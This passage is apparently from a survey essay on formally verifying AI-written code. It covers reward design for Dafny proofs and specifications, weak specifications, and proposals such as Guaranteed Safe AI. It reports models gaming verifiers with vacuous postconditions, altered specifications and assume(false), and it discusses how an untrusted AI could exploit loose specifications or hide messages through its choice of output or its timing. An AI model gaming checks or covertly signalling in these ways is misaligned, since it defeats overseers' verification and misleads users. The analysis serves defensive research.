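In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later replaced the credit for compiling with credit for progress on the proof. Dafny breaks a proof into obligations, such as showing that an array index is in range or that a postcondition holds. An unfinished program scores between 0 and 1, based on the weighted share of obligations it meets. The total is fixed before the attempt, so adding easy obligations, such as the loop invariant `true`, doesn't raise the score.

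A complete proof earns a reward of at least 2. If a program verifies only because the model altered the specification, an audit lowers its score to 0 or less, below that of an honest partial attempt. A program that assumes something it should have proved scores −2 or less. With this reward, a 35B model went from verifying 66.1% of unseen code-writing tasks to 93.5%. It reached 71.0% with the same settings but a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

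The audit compares the specification in the finished program with the original, so it detects every change but not a weakness already in the original. If the original requires only `result >= 0`, returning 0 passes the audit and earns the full score. The formal specification is also the only description of each task, whereas Tan's model had an English description of the problem. The tasks came from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written programs, which probably reduces the risk of weak specifications but doesn't remove it. Tan's filter rejected 149 of the 443 DafnyBench tasks in the vericoding benchmark, but the thesis doesn't report how many of those had weak specifications.

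In another experiment, Ma and colleagues added a check from outside the specification. The model had to fix a reported problem in a real Python project and write a small verified program that captured the required behaviour. Before training, it fully verified the small program for 76.1% of unseen problems, and its fix passed the project's hidden tests for 59.6%. After training, the figures were 88.1% and 72.5%. The gap stayed at about 16 points, which is mildly reassuring, though the reward in this experiment also included hidden test results on the training problems. The verifier never examines the fix itself, so a weak specification is only one possible reason for the gap.

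### Writing specifications for fixed programs

If the program is fixed and the model writes the specification, the easiest way to pass the verifier is to write one that requires nothing. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, saw this happen when they trained models to add specifications to Dafny programs. When they rewarded only valid syntax and successful verification, the models wrote postconditions such as `11 > 10` and `500 <= 5000`, which are true whatever the program does.

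*AlphaVerus* (2024), an earlier system that translated verified programs from Dafny to Rust, had a related problem. Without a critique step, it learned to insert `assume(false)` into its translations. A simple rule can forbid that statement, but the system also produced translations with small gaps in their specifications.

Yan and colleagues responded by adding a reward for any specification that Dafny could prove at least as strong as a reference. The specification's precondition had to admit every input the reference admits, and its postcondition had to imply the reference's. The table shows the results for their largest model, with 14 billion parameters.

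| Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Then rewarded for syntax and verification | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Then also rewarded for strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding verification alone raised the share of verified specifications by 30 percentage points but the share of strong ones by only 3. Rewarding strength led to fewer successful proofs but many more useful specifications.

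Even so, one of their showcase examples has a gap. The program looks for the letter p in a grid of n rows and n columns and returns its position. The model trained without the strength reward wrote a specification requiring only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than n. The model trained with it wrote one requiring that the grid contain no p if both coordinates are −1, and that the coordinates give the position of a p if neither is −1. Yan and colleagues call this strictly stronger than the reference. But as printed, it doesn't cover results in which just one coordinate is −1, so a program that always returns (−1, 0) satisfies it.

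### Rewarding specifications that reject wrong outputs

Yan and colleagues' references came from a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their quality depends on that model. *SpecRL*, by Huang and colleagues, does not use references in its reward. Before training, a language model proposes inputs for each program, and running the program gives the real outputs. The language model then proposes wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept. Lahiri had used altered outputs to evaluate specifications, and *SpecRL* makes them part of the reward.

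Their example is again the method that returns the largest element of an array. As before, the weak specification requires a non-empty array and guarantees only that the result is no smaller than any element. The stronger one drops the precondition and also guarantees that the result is one of the elements when the array is non-empty.

| Input | Real output | Altered output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
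|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The weak specification rejects one of the four altered outputs, and the stronger one rejects three. Both accept 99 for the empty array, the weak one because its precondition excludes that input and the stronger one because its clauses have nothing to apply to. Adding a clause to the stronger specification that requires −1 for an empty array would make it reject all four.

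The reward is the sum of four parts: 0.05 if the answer contains readable Dafny code, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and 0.50 times the fraction of altered outputs that the specification rejects. Each part depends on success in the one before. The weak specification earns 0.625, the stronger one 0.875 and the complete one 1. The first three parts alone would give all three specifications 0.50, so training on them would not favor the complete one.

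Without further safeguards, `ensures true` would earn 0.50 under this reward, while a sensible specification that Dafny couldn't verify would earn only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give 0 to vacuous conditions such as `ensures true` and `requires false`, and to answers that change the program or contain `assume` statements. An almost vacuous condition can still avoid this penalty. For example, a specification requiring only that the result be at least −1 accepts all four altered outputs, but would presumably still earn 0.50 because it isn't a tautology.

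Another of their examples shows why a graded reward can work better than a comparison with a reference. A method reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference specification requires that such an item exist if the answer is yes, but not the converse, so a method that always answers no would satisfy it. The reference rejects two of eight altered answers. GPT-4's common-elements specification also lacks the converse.

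A model trained against such references added a clause for a match in the first position. Its specification rejected five of the eight but still earned the full reward, because it was stronger than the reference. The model trained with altered outputs wrote that the answer is yes if and only if a match exists, which rejects all eight.

### How much the reward helped

The main test used 232 long programs that the models had not trained on. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, with eight tries per program.

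| Training | Verified | Altered outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| Then rewarded for matching or beating a reference | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| Then rewarded for rejecting altered outputs | 16.8% | 27.0% |

In their abstract, Huang and colleagues report relative improvements of 49.96% and 26.46% over imitation. Both measures rose by a little under 6 percentage points, and the model still failed to produce a verified specification for five out of six programs. With one try instead of eight, its specifications rejected 24.3% of altered outputs, but Dafny verified only 10.4% of the programs, so the rejection figure must include specifications that Dafny did not verify.

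Better specifications may also have helped with verification. These programs contain several methods, and a correct method can fail verification if it calls another whose specification is too weak.

To find out what each part of the reward contributes, Huang and colleagues retrained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out one part at a time. When they removed the reward for rejecting altered outputs, the one-try rejection rate fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. When they removed the reward for verification instead, the rejection rate rose to 29.4%, but the model verified fewer programs than before reinforcement learning. Without the verifier, a self-contradictory specification would get a perfect rejection score, because it rejects every output, including the right one.

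The altered outputs are a finite sample, about 12 for each program, so a specification could reject them all and still be incomplete. Huang and colleagues also had to leave out programs whose specifications a computer can't execute. Checking the altered outputs by proof would have let them include such programs, but it took eight times as long on the ten programs they timed.

### Fidelity to the program and fidelity to intent

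*SpecRL* treats the program as the standard of correctness. Suppose a method meant to return the largest element always returns the first one by mistake. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] it returns 3, and the list of "wrong" outputs may include 5, the answer the user wants. A specification that requires the largest element would fail verification, while one that requires the first element could earn the full reward. Wang and colleagues found that models shown faulty code often write specifications that match the fault, and this reward would reinforce that tendency.

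Huang and colleagues say they don't try to infer intent that is missing from the code. This is reasonable for their purpose, since anyone verifying code that calls a method needs to know what the method really does. But a specification produced this way can't reveal that the method is wrong.

The same reward also discourages specifications that deliberately allow more than one correct output. Suppose a program for MIT's search task searches [5, 7, 5] from the front for the value 5 and returns position 0. Position 2 is equally acceptable, but it can be used as an altered output that the specification is supposed to reject. A specification that accepts either position then loses points, while one that requires the first position gets the full reward. A later version of the program that searched from the back would fail verification against the stricter specification.

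## Proofs about code from an untrusted author

Users of a model that writes a program returning 0 because Dafny accepts it can't assume that the model attempted the task. The model isn't malicious, but people who buy code from a dishonest stranger have the same problem. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes that in such cases a person write the specification, an AI write the program and a proof that the program meets it, and a small checker verify the proof. Nobody then has to trust the AI or read its code, but whether the program does the intended task depends on how much freedom the specification leaves the AI.

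### Why a proof needs no list of attacks

*Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, a 2026 essay on the blog Structure and Guarantees, makes the case for proof. Security engineers usually try to block every known kind of attack, while attackers keep inventing new ones. The essay is mainly about attacks that let an outsider run their own code inside someone else's program. It argues that a specification can exclude all of these without mentioning any:

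1. The specification forbids at least one behaviour that a program could produce. Call it BAD.
2. An attacker who can run any code inside the program can make it do BAD.
3. Someone has proved that the program never violates the specification, whatever input it receives.
4. Therefore no attacker can run arbitrary code inside it.

The essay's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. A full specification requires the correct sum for every request, while a much weaker one requires only a positive answer. Either is enough for the argument, because an attacker who controlled the service could make it return 0, which violates both.

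The second step assumes complete control over the answer. If a flaw only let a customer double the answer, it would still be positive, so a proof of the weak specification would not rule out the flaw. The third step can fail because of a precondition. If the specification assumes that both numbers are positive, it allows any result for a request that contains −5, and an attacker can send such a request. The specification therefore has to cover every request that could arrive, including invalid ones.

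### What a dishonest author can still deliver

An author chooses the program, while an outside attacker has to work with one that someone else wrote. A dishonest author would avoid BAD, because it would make the proof fail, and look for something harmful that the specification allows. The table shows both tests applied to the adding service and to sorting.

| Specification | Could injected code violate it? | A wrong program that satisfies it |
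|---|---|---|
| The service may return anything | No | One that always returns 0 |
| The service returns a positive number | Yes, by returning 0 | One that always returns 1 |
| The service returns the sum | Yes, by returning 0 | None |
| The sorted output is ordered | Yes, by returning [2, 1] | One that always returns an empty list |
| The sorted output is an ordered permutation of the input | Yes, by returning [2, 1] | None |

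A proof only that the output is in order protects a sorting service from outsiders who want to run code on it, but gives almost no protection from the service's author. Adding the permutation clause, which requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, determines the output, so it no longer depends on who wrote the program.

The essay also describes an online-shopping agent with a bug that repeats the last order. Even a specification that only sets a spending limit would expose this bug, because the repeated order could be very expensive. But a dishonest author could satisfy the same specification with an agent that buys unwanted goods from the author's own shop and always stays under the limit. To exclude such an agent, the specification would have to require the user's approval for each order, which the essay also suggests.

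The table covers only what a program returns. A sort could meet both clauses and still take a minute longer whenever the list contains a particular number, so anyone timing it could learn whether that number is in the list. The essay acknowledges that specifications can overlook leaks of this kind. Its reassurance about learned components, such as neural networks, applies only to those that the specification doesn't need to mention.

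### Leaving the author no choice

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals for checking an AI's outputs against a safety specification and a formal model of the world before they take effect. One objection is that a very capable AI could hide a message in an answer that passes every check. Nora Ammann addresses this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* by requiring a proof that the answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information.

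An ordinary specification can let a program convey much more information. When a program sorts ten records with equal keys, its choice among the acceptable arrangements can convey almost 22 bits, enough to spell any four-letter word. This is harmless if the author is honest, but with an untrusted author it may be worth requiring a stable sort, which allows only one arrangement, even if no user cares about the order of ties. Where it is too hard to prove that only one answer is acceptable, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice of answer can carry.

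Ammann's limit applies to a single answer. If the AI delivers a program instead, it can still choose the program's text and speed, even when the program's outputs are proven unique. A commenter on Ammann's post points out that even with single answers, an AI could convey information by answering some questions faster than others.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Critics argue that formal code can be as sloppy as any other code, and that a valid proof may not prove what its readers think it does. Suppose Alice asks a model to verify a complicated sorting program that contains a bug. The model writes a simpler program without the bug and proves that one correct. The proof is valid, but Alice's program still has the bug. Or suppose the model translates her program into Lean and proves that the translation gives the same results whenever the original stops. If the original loops forever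 on some lists, the theorem doesn't cover those lists.

A badly chosen definition can also let a wrong program satisfy the specification. A postcondition that requires `Ordered(output)` and `IsPermutation(input, output)` looks complete to a reader who trusts the names. But if `IsPermutation` compares only the lengths of the lists, [0, 0, 0, 0] is an acceptable output for [3, 1, 2, 1].

Proving the right statement doesn't make the code well written. A model may write definitions that are correct but awkward to reason about, which makes the proof harder to repair when someone later changes the program.

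*When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by one of Lean's developers, recommends formal specifications as a defence against deliberately planted flaws. An adversary can study the tests and design a flaw to evade them, whereas a specification defines "correct" independently of the AI that wrote the code. The essay argues that nobody can game a proof, because it covers all inputs. A proof does cover all inputs, but an adversary can still exploit any wrong outputs the specification allows.

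In the essay's main example, Claude, a general-purpose model, converted the compression library zlib to Lean with little human guidance and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. The theorem holds at every compression level for data smaller than 1 GiB. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, because it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original or to follow the zlib format. Claude's version also passed the library's existing tests, which is better evidence that it compresses data.

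The theorem also doesn't cover files that the program didn't compress itself, such as damaged or malicious ones. In April 2026, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported two faults found by testing the verified program with unusual inputs. Neither contradicted the proofs. One let an attacker stop the program from working, which the post attributes to a missing specification, and the other was in software that the proofs assume is correct.

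*When AI Writes the World's Software* also suggests a way to get a much stronger specification. The user and the AI write a slow program simple enough to be obviously correct, and the AI then writes a fast version and proves the two equivalent. To check a 900-line sorting program, Alice would read perhaps ten lines of insertion sort. The proof would guarantee that both programs always give the same output, which would rule out a program that always returns an empty list, even if nobody had thought of that case. However, the fast program would also reproduce any mistakes in the simple one and any unintended choices, such as how to order records with equal keys.

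### Systems that are hard to specify

You can write an obviously correct ten-line program for sorting, but not for a web browser. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, a 2025 essay by Mike Dodds, argues that most systems have no coherent specification and that nobody could write one with present methods. The most useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They describe what happens at a clear boundary, designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system does. Sorting meets all these conditions, as do compilers, cryptographic libraries and the small cores of some operating systems. Formal verification has had its successes in these areas.

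The PDF format doesn't belong on that list, even though it has an official standard and many working programs. Users blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does so a little differently. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, but it neither matched what existing readers do nor settled what they should do. The team couldn't classify most files in a large collection of PDFs as either good or bad.

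If Dodds is right, making proofs easier to produce won't help much with such systems. Dodds expects that AI could soon let people verify every compiler, but that they would then be stuck, because AI can't tell them what they want. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes a related problem, "specification inversion", in which someone has to write a flawless and comprehensive specification before anyone can prove AI-written code fully correct.

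Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes a stronger claim about systems that act in the physical world. A proof applies to symbols and rules, and for most of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers, nobody has rules that describe the world accurately enough. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. This gave them a guarantee about the computer's programming, but it didn't guarantee that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA synthesis machine safe, since the proof would require a formal definition of harm and a detailed model of the human body.

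Martinez Suñe replied that Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't depend on a zero failure rate but aims for a quantifiable limit on the probability of harm. Ammann added that a model of the world can be reliable without being exact. For example, it can be true that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. For viruses, Ammann suggested rejecting any virus whose proteins might let it enter a human cell. That would also block some useful gene therapies, so the specification would be unsound relative to what users want. It would also be incomplete, because infection is only one kind of harm.

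Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal about DNA machines, commented under Ammann's post that the proof would only need to show that the machine can't make any sequence outside a list approved by a safety board. This specification is short and precise, but its value depends on the board's judgement.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the Hypothesis testing library, objects that a formal model of the world only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. The objection is fair, but moving the problem can help if the new problem is one people can handle. For example, nobody knows how to write a formula for "harmless", but a board can examine a list of DNA sequences.

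Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and proposes it for systems such as power grids and supply chains. One commenter still considers it unrealistic to expect useful safety properties for such systems and wants to see a working demonstration.

### What to read instead of the code

Both sides accept that people have to read the specification and decide whether to trust it. They disagree about how often it will be short enough to read, complete enough to rely on and stable enough to last. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, an essay by a supporter of formal methods, takes a middle position. It argues that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. The essay is optimistic about pure functions, such as sorting, which only return a value. It considers human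 values far too vague to specify, and expects that an AI under pressure to satisfy a specification of them would exploit it.

For code from an untrusted author, a reviewer who skips the program still needs to read:

- the preconditions and postconditions, with every definition they use
- anything the proof assumes without establishing it, including assumptions about the network and other software
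- the evidence that the program in the proof is the one that will run

The reviewer also needs a reliable way to check the proof. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe a fault in its checker that the developers fixed in July, and recommend a separate tool for proofs that may be dishonest.

For a large system, this could mean reading a great deal, because an application depends on a programming language, a compiler and a processor. The definition of a popular language alone can fill a book. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, another essay from Structure and Guarantees, explains how to avoid most of that reading by joining the proofs of each part into one proof about the whole system. Suppose an application relies on getting a safe default value when it asks for the 101st element of a 100-element list, but the compiler's specification allows anything to happen. Separate proofs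 of the application and the compiler could both succeed, but joining them would fail because of this mismatch. Since the joined proof checks that the layers agree, a reviewer needs to read only the specifications of the application and the lowest layer. The essay describes an internet-connected lightbulb controller that researchers verified this way, from its software down to its digital hardware.

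With this method, the reviewer doesn't have to read the intermediate specifications, but the method doesn't fix a weak top-level specification. Reading that specification carefully may not be enough. Misu and colleagues' experienced reviewers approved one that allowed the empty list, and they had no reason to suspect its author of hiding anything. If the untrusted author also wrote the specification, the reviewer should look for the most harmful program it allows, or write a new specification without the author's help.

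When each input has only one right output, the reviewer can also ask for a uniqueness proof like those Djinnlang's compiler requires. Checking that the specification accepts a correct example then rules out every wrong output for that input, including those nobody thought to test.
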